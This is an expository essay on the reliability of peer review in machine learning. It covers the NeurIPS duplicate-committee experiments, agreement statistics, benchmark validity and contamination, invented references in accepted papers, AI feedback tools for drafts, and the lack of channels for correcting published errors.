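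Journal-first papers are better integrated in software engineering. ICSE listed 48 in 2018 and gave them 20-minute talks, mostly in the same sessions as its own technical papers. FSE also mixed the two in 2025. The 48 papers came from three journals; for comparison, TSE has published about 85 papers a year on average. These figures show which authors got a chance to present, but they don't measure readership. A poster among more than 5,000 others might attract fewer readers than a preprint that circulates online.

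The most important objection for the quality of evidence is that preprints leave readers to do the checking. LeCun thought readers would ignore bad papers and examine interesting ones closely. Halpern and Parkes doubted that this would work unless recognised authorities organised it. They knew of no successful system in which people simply attached reviews to papers. Part of the problem, they thought, was that the reviewers readers most want to hear from are busy, and that volunteers would cover an odd assortment of papers.

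ICLR's first meeting supports their doubts, since volunteers wrote far fewer comments than assigned reviewers did reviews. But the conference was small and every paper had assigned reviewers, so it can't show how much volunteers would do if nobody else were checking. LeCun also conceded that papers by prominent authors would attract many comments while those by unknown authors might attract none. So a little-known university's preprint about a coding agent could go months before anyone asked whether the model had seen the bug fixes. At TMLR, an editor would have to find three reviewers to assess whether the evidence supported the claims, even if none of them thought the agent was important.

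## Whether reviewers agree on which papers are good

Three reviewers at TMLR might accept a paper that three others would have rejected, and the same is true of every journal and conference. If the decision depends mostly on who reviews the paper, readers learn little about the paper from its acceptance. The most direct way to find out how much the reviewers affect the decision is to have two groups review the same papers separately, which NeurIPS has done twice.

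### The two NeurIPS experiments

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that two NeurIPS committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers they both reviewed in 2014. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs that year, had randomly chosen 170 of the 1,678 submissions for review by both committees, and four dropped out. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the necessary expertise. Area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment, but reviewers did not. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee, and the conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted.

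In 2021, when the conference received more than 9,000 submissions, four new program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. This time the area chairs also did not know which papers were duplicated. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when authors received their first reviews.

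| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580, including 118 that authors withdrew |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of papers not accepted that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The overall disagreement in 2014 was not very surprising. Cortes had predicted 25 percent, Lawrence 20 percent, and the median guess in an online forecast was about 30 percent. Many researchers were more disturbed that each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. That figure is based on few papers, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38 and 64 percent of accepted papers would have been accepted again by a second committee. The 2021 experiment included far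 more papers and again found that about half would have been rejected.

The fall in disagreement from 25.9 percent in 2014 to 23.0 percent in 2021 probably doesn't reflect a real change. The 2021 figure counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, whereas the 2014 figure covers only papers that went through the whole process. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves out the withdrawn papers and gets 26.6 percent for 2021, slightly more than in 2014.

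Some authors in 2021 also distorted the comparison by responding mainly to the committee that had given them better scores. In 50 cases they responded only to that committee. This could have made the committees disagree more, but the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers, so these cases account for very little of the disagreement.

### How much better than chance

Two committees that chose papers at random would still agree on most of them, because both reject most papers. If each accepts 25 percent, the chance that committee A accepts a paper and committee B rejects it is 0.25 × 0.75, and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent of papers. The real committees disagreed on 25.9 percent in 2014, which is 31 percent less than random committees would. In 2021, the average acceptance rate was 22.7 percent, so random committees would have disagreed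 on 35.1 percent of papers. The real committees' disagreement rate was 35 percent lower than that.

This improvement equals Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, as long as both committees accept papers at the same rate. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both committees accept a share p of papers and disagree on a share d, observed agreement is 1 − d. Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). Substituting these gives

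κ = (2p(1 − p) − d) / 2p(1 − p),

which is the fall in disagreement relative to chance. The rate of 25 percent for 2014 is rounded and includes the four papers that dropped out. Without them, kappa is 0.33. Leaving out the withdrawn papers in 2021 gives 0.31. On this like-for-like basis, the two experiments found practically the same level of agreement, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

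A low disagreement rate can be misleading when a committee selects few papers. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight", and the other recommended 25. Only three papers were on both lists. The committees therefore disagreed on just 48 of 882 papers, or 5.4 percent, but this is only 8 percent lower than the rate expected by chance. Each committee rejected outright more than half of the other's spotlights. Area chairs also consider how broad a paper's appeal is when they choose talks, and this may be harder to agree on than whether the paper belongs at the conference. Either way, a spotlight is weak evidence that a paper is better than the others.

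Accepting more papers would not have made the committees' decisions much more consistent relative to chance. If the committees had also accepted every rejected paper that area chairs considered a close call, their acceptance rate would have been 34.4 percent. The share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected would have fallen from 50.6 to 42.7 percent, but the committees would still have improved on chance by 35 percent. ICSE's low acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that its decisions are more consistent.

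### How noisy one review is

A simple model shows how much of this disagreement could come from the reviewers' scores. Suppose each paper has a quality, meaning the average score it would get from all suitable reviewers, and each actual score is this quality plus an independent error. Choose the scale so that quality has a variance of 1 across papers, and call the variance of the error v. Averaging n reviews reduces the error variance to v/n, so a committee's average score has a total variance of 1 + v/n. Two committees have only the paper's quality in common, so the covariance of their averages is 1, and their correlation is

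r = 1 / (1 + v/n).

In 2014, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. With three reviewers per paper, the ratio of noise variance to quality variance in one reviewer's score is v = 3 × (1/0.55 − 1), or about 2.45, so the scores of two individual reviewers would correlate at only 1/(1 + 2.45) = 0.29. In 2021, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. Huang calculates that two individual reviewers' scores would then correlate at 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers per paper, which seems to have been the usual number, or 0.32 if it had three.

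"Noise" here includes differences of taste as well as carelessness. Averaging more reviews reduces the effect of both, but slowly. Six reviewers per committee would raise the correlation to 0.71, and it would take about 22 to reach 0.9. With 22 reviews per paper, ICLR 2026 would have needed some 430,000 reviews, more than five times as many as reviewers wrote.

The model also shows which papers depend most on luck. The table is based on the assumptions that quality and errors follow a bell curve and that a committee accepts the quarter of papers with the highest average scores from three reviewers.

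| Paper's true quality | Chance that a committee accepts it | Chance that two committees disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 10% of submissions | 1% | 2% |
| Better than 50% | 16% | 26% |
| Better than 75% | 40% | 48% |
| Better than 90% | 66% | 45% |
| Better than 99% | 94% | 11% |

The model predicts that if the conference repeated its review, the decisions would differ on about 25 percent of papers and about half of the accepted papers would change, which fits the 2014 results well. In the model, outstanding papers nearly always get in, and very poor ones hardly ever do. A paper around the 75th percentile, which would just qualify if reviewers made no errors, has a roughly even chance of acceptance.

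Although about half the accepted papers would change with a different committee, about 63 percent of them belong in the top quarter in the model. This is because a committee's decisions match the papers' true quality more often than they match the decisions of another noisy committee. Resubmission makes acceptance a weaker sign of quality. If the imagined team's paper on a coding agent is exactly average, it has a 16 percent chance of getting into one conference, but a 40 percent chance of getting into at least one of three similar conferences.

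One result from 2014 doesn't fit. Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 scores from the whole conference, separating the judgement shared by all reviewers of a paper from each reviewer's general leniency and individual opinion of the paper. After they removed leniency, shared judgement and individual opinion contributed about equally to the variation in scores, which is the source of their widely quoted estimate that half of it is subjective. That would make v about 1, and averages of three reviews should then correlate at 0.75. The measured correlation of 0.55 is about three standard errors lower. Cortes and Lawrence consider their model consistent with the experiment, but they compare the measured figure with 0.50, the correlation the model implies for two individual reviewers.

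A possible explanation is that reviewers of the same paper influence one another. Huang points out that when reviewers read each other's reports and their scores converge, a model fitted to the final scores wrongly counts this convergence as paper quality. The convergence does not make separate committees agree much more. In 2021, the correlation between committees was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards. Agreement among the reviewers of one paper can therefore make their decision look more reliable than it is.

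### What the committees disagreed about

After the 2021 decisions, the program chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. They received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48 percent of the answers, the respondent said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the respondent stood by their own committee, and in 7 percent, they thought the other committee was right. Some of the disputes were about how much a contribution mattered. In others, one committee had found similar earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

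Serious errors seem to explain few of the disputes. Among the papers that only one committee accepted, the program chairs rejected just four because the other committee had found what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. This is somewhat reassuring, but the count leaves out flaws that both committees missed.

Even people who know a paper well may disagree about how good it is. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS authors in 2021 to rank their own submissions. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had preferred the rejected one also about a third of the time. Part of the disagreement between committees may therefore be impossible to remove, because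 researchers value different things.

Reviewers also notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 duplicated papers from 2021 into separate comments. Only 34 percent of the comments had a match in the other committee's reviews, even counting matches that made the same point at a different level of detail, and 81 percent of the distinct issues were each raised by only one reviewer. For the coding-agent paper, one committee might ask whether the model had seen the bug fixes in training, while the other asks about computing costs instead.

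### Agreement and correctness

Committees can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references, which is a bad criterion. They add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is always at a disadvantage.

Liu and colleagues tested whether criticisms that reviewers agree on are more likely to be right. They had a language model check reviewers' comments on 101 of the papers against the text. The text clearly contradicted 18 percent of the concrete comments, which were those that the paper itself could settle. Comments made by both committees were right no more often than comments made by only one. Area chairs were much more likely to repeat an issue in their summary if several reviewers had raised it (57 percent for three or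 more reviewers, 6 percent for one), but whether the issue was correct did not affect how likely they were to repeat it.

The 18 percent may be too high because the data come only from accepted papers, and Liu and colleagues had the final versions, not the ones reviewers read. Most of the contradicted comments were complaints that something was missing, and authors may have added it in response. The same problem affects the comparison between shared and unshared comments, since authors are probably more likely to fix something that two committees complain about. The result is still a good reason not to take reviewers' agreement as proof.

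The paper proposes a shared checklist, drawn from past reviews, of points that a language model can check. In a study with 20 participants, the checklist cut the error in ranking papers from 0.48 to 0.22. But the study measured error against the conference's 2021 ranking, so participants came closer to the usual opinion of reviewers, which isn't necessarily correct.

Later citations are another way to judge reviewers' choices, although they measure influence, not correctness. About seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found practically no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations for the 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between scores and citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good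 ones.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and such a narrow range tends to hide any relationship between scores and citations. A correlation of 0.22 is also weak, accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in the logarithm of citations. And the rejected papers that nobody could trace may have been the weakest. Still, reviewers plainly missed some influential work, since the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

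Reviewers predicted citations slightly better when the form asked them directly whether a paper might have a major impact, and their answers correlated with citations of accepted papers at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, which correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations.

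Authors' opinions of their own papers may also contain useful information. At ICML in 2023, authors with several submissions ranked them, and researchers used the rankings to adjust the reviewers' scores. One version of the method reduced the estimated error in the scores by about 21 percent, according to *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The rankings did not affect decisions, so authors had no reason to rank their papers dishonestly. In 2026, ICML began a randomised trial in which the adjusted scores are used in decisions.

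### Whether reviewing has got worse

The two NeurIPS experiments found no decline in consistency up to 2021. The evidence for later years is only indirect. Huang used public scores to simulate pairs of committees at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, a period when submissions grew about 24-fold. Estimated disagreement was between 20 and 25 percent, with no robust trend. When Huang held the number of reviewers at two, disagreement rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year, but roughly two thirds of that rise came from changes in which papers authors withdrew. The method also somewhat underestimates disagreement. With four reviewers, it gave 21.9 percent for 2021, while NeurIPS measured 26.6 percent.

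Reviews have not obviously got worse either. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 reviews per year from each of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review. They measured how much each review covered, whether it asked for specific changes and whether it referred to particular parts of the paper. Neither median quality nor the quality of the worst tenth of reviews fell consistently at any of the three venues. They suggest that researchers may notice more bad reviews because there are more reviews.

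These measures agree moderately well with human ratings, but a long, specific review can still be wrong. The public reviews from NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review are also mostly of accepted papers. The common belief that reviewing has collapsed lacks support, but reviewers could have become worse at spotting errors without any change in these measures.

Papers with the same average score can have different chances of acceptance depending on their research area, a problem that duplicate committees would mostly miss. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the acceptance rate was 52.6 percent in the five most successful topics and 6.6 percent in the five least successful. Those are the extremes of 55 topics over six years. In 2026 alone,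 the typical gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

This doesn't prove that ICLR treats some topics unfairly, because reviewers in one field may give lower scores to equally good papers, and area chairs may be right to correct for it. But two committees reviewing the same paper are normally both made up of specialists in its area. If that area has unusually harsh standards or a shared blind spot, both committees will have it, and their matching decisions will be counted as agreement in the experiment.

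### Software engineering and journals

No comparable experiment exists for ICSE. The nearest evidence is a 2016 survey of people who had written or reviewed papers for ICSE between 2014 and 2016, reported in *A Community's Perspective on the Status and Future of Peer Review* (Prechelt, Graziotin and Méndez Fernández, 2017). Of the 932 people invited, 241 responded, most of them senior. On average, they considered about a third of the reviews they received good and another third reasonable. They called 20 percent unhelpful, meaning they lacked substance, and 10 percent grossly faulty, meaning they misunderstood or ignored key facts about the paper. The most common explanations were that reviewers spent too little time or did not know the topic well enough.

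Prechelt and colleagues infer that acceptance decisions must be very noisy, which is plausible, but the survey didn't measure this. Respondents were judging reviews of their own work, and authors are not neutral about that. In 2021, NeurIPS authors typically gave their papers a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26 percent. The question also covered all the reviews respondents had received as authors, so the answers may reflect journals and other conferences as much as ICSE. The survey also predates ICSE's switch to double-anonymous review in 2018.

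For journals, the main evidence is on agreement between individual reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts from journals in various fields. Agreement averaged 0.17 on kappa and 0.34 on correlation-type measures.

The journal kappa of 0.17 is not directly comparable with the 0.33 from NeurIPS, because the journal figure measures agreement between individual reviewers, while the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between whole committees, each of which had several reviews, a rebuttal and an area chair. Under the noise model, if individual NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 had each accepted their favourite quarter of papers, two of them would have agreed with a kappa of about 0.17, the same as the journal average. Their scores would have correlated at 0.29, close to the journals' 0.34. So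 there is no sign that journal reviewers are individually better or worse judges than NeurIPS reviewers, and no direct evidence on whether editors' decisions are more consistent than committees'.

Kappa can understate agreement when one outcome is much more common than the other. If two committees each accept 5 percent of papers and disagree on 6 percent, they agree on 94 percent, but their kappa is only 0.37. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt International, argues for other measures for this reason. The journal's reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but not about which to reject. Their recommendations were not associated with later citations, much as with the accepted papers at NeurIPS.

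### What a trial at ICSE or a journal could settle

A duplicate-committee trial at ICSE would show whether appointed committee members reach more consistent decisions than the much larger pool at NeurIPS, but it would have to duplicate far more than a tenth of submissions. For ICSE 2026, a tenth would have been about 147 papers, of which each committee would have accepted about 32. With so few, the estimated share of accepted papers that would survive a second review would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Duplicating half the submissions would reduce the margin to about 8 points but would require 50% more reviewing.

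*The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2018) describes how a smaller conference, the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms, had two committees each review every submission to one track. Each committee had 12 members, and the two were matched for seniority, gender, region and topic.

Revisions would complicate a trial at ICSE, and even more at a journal, because two groups of reviewers would ask for different changes and soon produce two different papers. The organisers could compare the groups' first recommendations, let one group handle the revision, and then ask the other to judge the final version without seeing the correspondence. If reviewers who took no part in the revision agreed much more about revised papers than about first drafts, that would be good evidence that revision fixes real weaknesses, as supporters of journals believe, rather than just satisfying particular reviewers.

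The same trial could give a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose each group finds serious flaws in 20 papers, and 10 of those papers are on both lists. Each group has found half of the papers the other found, which suggests that each catches about half of all flawed papers. There would then be about 40 flawed papers, including 10 that neither group noticed. This assumes that the groups find flaws independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for data leakage like that in the civil-war studies, which no reviewer could have detected without running the code, so the true number would probably be higher.

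## Whether accepted machine-learning results hold up

Data leakage is one of several faults in machine-learning experiments that are hard to detect without running the code, which reviewers seldom have time to do. ICML 2026 gave reviewers four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March. In that time, a careful reviewer can follow the argument, check the conclusions against the tables, notice that an obvious competing method is missing and perhaps work through a short proof. Repeating the experiments could require confidential data or more computing power than most universities have.

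Many reviewers don't look at the code even when they have it. In a survey of NeurIPS 2019 reviewers, reported by Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, reviewers said 5,298 times that authors had supplied code, 2,255 times (43 percent) that they had looked at it, and 1,315 times (25 percent) that it had helped them. Looking at code takes far less effort than running it. These figures are seven years old, and reviewers may check more today because AI agents can do much of the work of getting somebody else's code to run.

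### How an experiment can mislead

Most experimental papers in machine learning claim that a new method beats existing ones. Researchers train a model on one set of data, choose its settings using a second set, called validation data, and hold back the test data until the end. They often use a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models.

A new method may outperform the baseline, the method it is compared with, only because the baseline was weak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a 2024 paper on a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The paper reported an improvement over a widely used optimizer, but another researcher found that the older optimizer had not been properly tuned. Reviewers could see the older optimizer's score in a table, but not how much better it might have been with proper tuning.

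Researchers can also tune a method on the test data, often without meaning to. Suppose the team with the coding agent tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 500 bugs and reports the best result. If all 20 are equally good and chance typically moves each score by two percentage points, the best score will be nearly four points too high on average. A field can make the same mistake collectively. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that when many groups work to improve their scores on one benchmark, they end up with methods suited to that benchmark in particular.

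A third weakness is too few random seeds. Training usually starts from random numbers, which a seed determines, and the same method can score differently with another seed. A paper that reports one run of each method may be comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one. Pineau and colleagues cite studies in which new methods were no better than old ones once researchers varied the starting values. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated at least 16 prominent publications, some of them six years old, in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error. They concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed.

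A benchmark is contaminated if a model was trained on its problems or similar ones. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is a well-known case. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, so Bean and colleagues think contamination probably explains part of the rise in GSM8K scores. A reviewer can ask about contamination but may have no way to inspect a commercial model's training data.

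Finally, a test may not measure what its name suggests. AIME, an American mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it solves problems with awkward numbers.

Readers can often spot a doubtful measure or missing error bars in a paper, but they can't detect an untuned baseline or repeated use of the test data unless the authors mention it.

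### What NeurIPS tried in 2019

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a checklist and a reproduction challenge to make results easier to verify. The organisers expected researchers to release code for accepted papers with new algorithms, but did not require it. In their final versions, 74.4 percent of accepted papers linked to code, up from less than half the year before. Only 40 percent of submissions had come with code, so the policy helped later readers more than it helped reviewers.

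Authors used the checklist to state what they had reported. For 87 percent of submissions, they said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics, yet for 36 percent they said error bars did not apply. Most of those submissions can't have been primarily about theory, since only 9 percent of all submissions gave it as their primary subject. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating a paper. For many of the questions, papers with a "yes" had a higher acceptance rate, but this may be because careful authors could answer "yes" more often. Pineau and colleagues did not determine how accurate the answers were.

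For the challenge, volunteers, many of them students doing a course project, chose accepted papers and tried to reproduce their results. They signed up for 173 papers, roughly 12 percent of those accepted, and NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. Pineau and colleagues did not calculate a success rate, because most reports were too detailed to reduce to a pass or fail. A rate also would not have represented the whole conference, because volunteers chose the papers.

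In a separate 2019 study, which Pineau and colleagues cite, Edward Raff obtained matching results for 63.5 percent of 255 papers, the closest figure to a success rate. The rate was 85 percent when the original authors helped and 4 percent when they didn't respond. This suggests that many papers left out necessary details, which is a different problem from a false result. But authors who were confident in their work may also have been more willing to help.

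Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. Other conferences adapted the checklist, and the challenge gradually became a place to publish. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the challenge began as a small experiment at ICLR in 2018, partnered with TMLR in 2023 and held its own meeting at Princeton in 2025. It is an official track at the NeurIPS meeting that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. The organisers had found that researchers get little credit for reproducing a paper, because the work isn't new in the usual sense.

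Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must first accept a paper, and a committee then checks mainly whether it fits the track. Failed and successful reproductions are equally welcome. Researchers present their work at NeurIPS, but the papers stay in TMLR, as in the joint track for journal papers.

### An audit of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues audited language-model benchmarks, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2018 to 2024. They narrowed these down using keywords and a language model, and 29 experts then examined 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The experts assessed whether each benchmark had construct validity, meaning that its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure.

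Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Such estimates matter a great deal for small benchmarks. If the coding agent fixed 40 percent of 500 bugs and its rival fixed 30 percent, the gain would be about three times its standard error, assuming the two results are independent. With 50 bugs, the gain would be about equal to its standard error, and chance could easily explain it.

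Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The audit shows that conferences often accept papers without evidence that a careful reader would want. It does not show that the results were wrong, because the experts did not rerun any experiments. A benchmark without error bars may still rank models correctly. The experts' judgements were also inconsistent. On 46 papers that two of them assessed, a version of kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.52. The audit did not cover journals.

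A weak benchmark can do more damage than a weak result about one model, because hundreds of later papers may rely on the benchmark. Reviewers of those papers are likely to accept a familiar benchmark without asking again what it measures.

### Invented references

References are much easier to check than experiments. Language models sometimes invent papers or attach the wrong authors to real ones, and reviewers have missed many of these errors. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting such errors, published 100 examples from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

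*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified two thirds of the 100 examples as complete inventions and another 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One example listed "John Smith and Jane Doe" as authors, and another "Firstname Lastname". Four were harder to catch because they gave a working link or identifier that led to a different paper. At least one invention may have originated elsewhere, since it had already appeared in an early version of another paper.

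Three other teams have counted the affected papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used an automatic checker that ignores ordinary errors such as a wrong year. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for titles that match no real work, and people verified each suspicious case. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three conferences on language technology.

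| Audit | Accepted papers examined | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, with GPTZero's data | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | At least one reference that GPTZero's staff confirmed as invented | 53 papers, or 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025, among other conferences | At least two references that are probably invented | About 5% at NeurIPS 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | At least one untraceable reference | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024; 1.61% in 2025 |
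| Sakai and colleagues | All papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, including workshops | At least one invented reference | Nearly 300 papers, half of them at EMNLP 2025 |

The two figures for NeurIPS 2025, 1.1 percent and 5 percent, are far apart, even though the higher one counts only papers with two or more invented references. The 1.1 percent is probably too low, because GPTZero reported finding hundreds of invented references but published only the 100 it had confirmed. The 5 percent probably includes some false alarms, because it relies on an automatic judgement that a reference is "likely" to be invented. The true share is uncertain, but the problem is clearly growing. Nature (2026) reports a rise from about 0.3 percent of papers in 2024 to 2.6 percent in 2025, apparently based on the analysis by Sakai and colleagues.

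NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers to flag invented references. But when Xu and colleagues surveyed about 90 researchers, 76.7 percent of those who review papers said they do not check references thoroughly.

#### What an invented reference says about a paper

The NeurIPS board told Fortune that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The board suggested that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

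The board is right that a paper with faulty references can still report a sound experiment. Reviewers who miss a faulty reference may also have spent their time on something more important. But if authors did not check that a paper they cite exists, readers have some reason to doubt that they checked their code and numbers. That reason is much weaker when the error is a wrong co-author on a real paper than when a made-up study is cited to support a central claim.

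Researchers disagree about the penalty for invented references. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, writes that the conference could retract papers it has already accepted or let authors correct the references. But corrections can remove the evidence. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), which introduces another checking tool, points out that outsiders cannot easily verify a report of an invented reference if the archive doesn't keep earlier versions of the paper.

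#### How ICLR checked its submissions

ICLR looked for invented references before accepting papers for 2026. Authors who used a language model had to disclose this and take responsibility for its output. ICLR treated an invented reference as a violation of its code of ethics. Ansari notes that GPTZero found invented references in submissions that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10, so some reviewers had evidently missed them.

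The organisers' software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore reviewed the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked every one. At least three people examined each flagged paper before the conference desk-rejected it, and authors could appeal. ICLR partly attributes its high number of desk rejections that year to this check, but the total of 779 also includes papers rejected for other violations.

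The language-technology conference ACL caught the problem later, when it checked the final versions of papers accepted for 2026 and found more than 100 that cited non-existent work. After people confirmed the cases, the program chairs rejected the papers, which then had to go through the normal resubmission process. Reviewers had already caught many others.

Software can search papers for suspicious references cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents per paper. At that price, scanning ICLR's 19,525 submissions would cost less than $800. Confirming the results takes much more work. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to go through 2,530 suspicious references. Conferences can check references before they publish a paper, but accurate references don't show whether the baseline was properly tuned.

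### What Google's Paper Assistant Tool found in drafts

AI tools can also look for errors in the research itself. Before ICML's 2026 deadline, Google offered authors its Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into sections and has Gemini models comment on each. It gave feedback on about 4,500 papers in less than two weeks, and only the authors saw the comments.

*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports the results of an author survey conducted after the program. Among respondents whose papers included theory, 35.4 percent said the AI tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31 percent said the feedback had led them to run new experiments. Researchers at Google wrote the paper with ICML's program chairs.

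The figures may not describe ICML authors in general, because authors chose whether to use the tool and then whether to answer the survey. It drew 869 responses, about one for every five papers. People with a striking experience, good or bad, may have been more likely to reply. If theorists responded at the same rate as everyone else and only respondents had found serious gaps, the share of all users with theory papers who found one would be about 7 percent instead of 35.4 percent.

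An author who spent an hour on a repair may have rescued a false theorem or only written out a step that any expert could have supplied. The survey recorded what authors believed, and nobody compared their papers with similar papers that had not gone through the tool. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, warn authors that the tool may flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

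Hundreds of authors answered the survey, and many of the theorists among them had been about to submit proofs with gaps they considered significant. Some papers therefore probably reach reviewers with similar gaps. How many of those papers get through review is unknown, because the survey covered drafts, not accepted papers.

### Why published errors stay uncorrected

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that reviewers will always miss some errors, and want conferences to deal with those errors after publication. Large machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, no regular way to attach a correction and no power to make authors withdraw. Authors therefore decide whether their paper is corrected, and they rarely withdraw accepted work even when they admit a mistake.

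Critics have little reason to spend months on a refutation. The researcher who found the untuned optimizer described the problem only on Twitter, saying the community would not value a paper about it. Reviewers who don't care about the original paper are unlikely to care about its refutation, and reviewers who worked on the original may be hostile. Even a published critique may not reach the original paper's readers. One reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) has 2 percent as many citations as the original.

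Award-winning and widely cited papers can still face serious objections. An ICML paper that won an award in 2022 claimed that compressing a dataset could protect people's privacy and still produce accurate models. Critics replied that a standard method did better, and that one of the proofs relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion. The paper on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. A reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

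#### The proposed track

As a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Researchers could challenge the experiments, assumptions or interpretation in a paper, including one of their own. Reviewers would ask whether a critique was correct, substantive, constructive and important. The original authors would have a role in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticised.

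The new reproducibility track at NeurIPS covers part of this. It accepts failed reproductions and tests of whether a result holds in new settings, but reproducibility must be a submission's central focus. A critic who can reproduce every number in a paper but thinks its conclusion is misleading might not qualify.

Some researchers may see no need for a separate track because the main conferences already publish important critiques, including the reassessment of reinforcement learning, which won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that such papers have a harder time in review, but their evidence is mostly anecdotes, some about their own disputes, and they cannot say how many good critiques reviewers have rejected.

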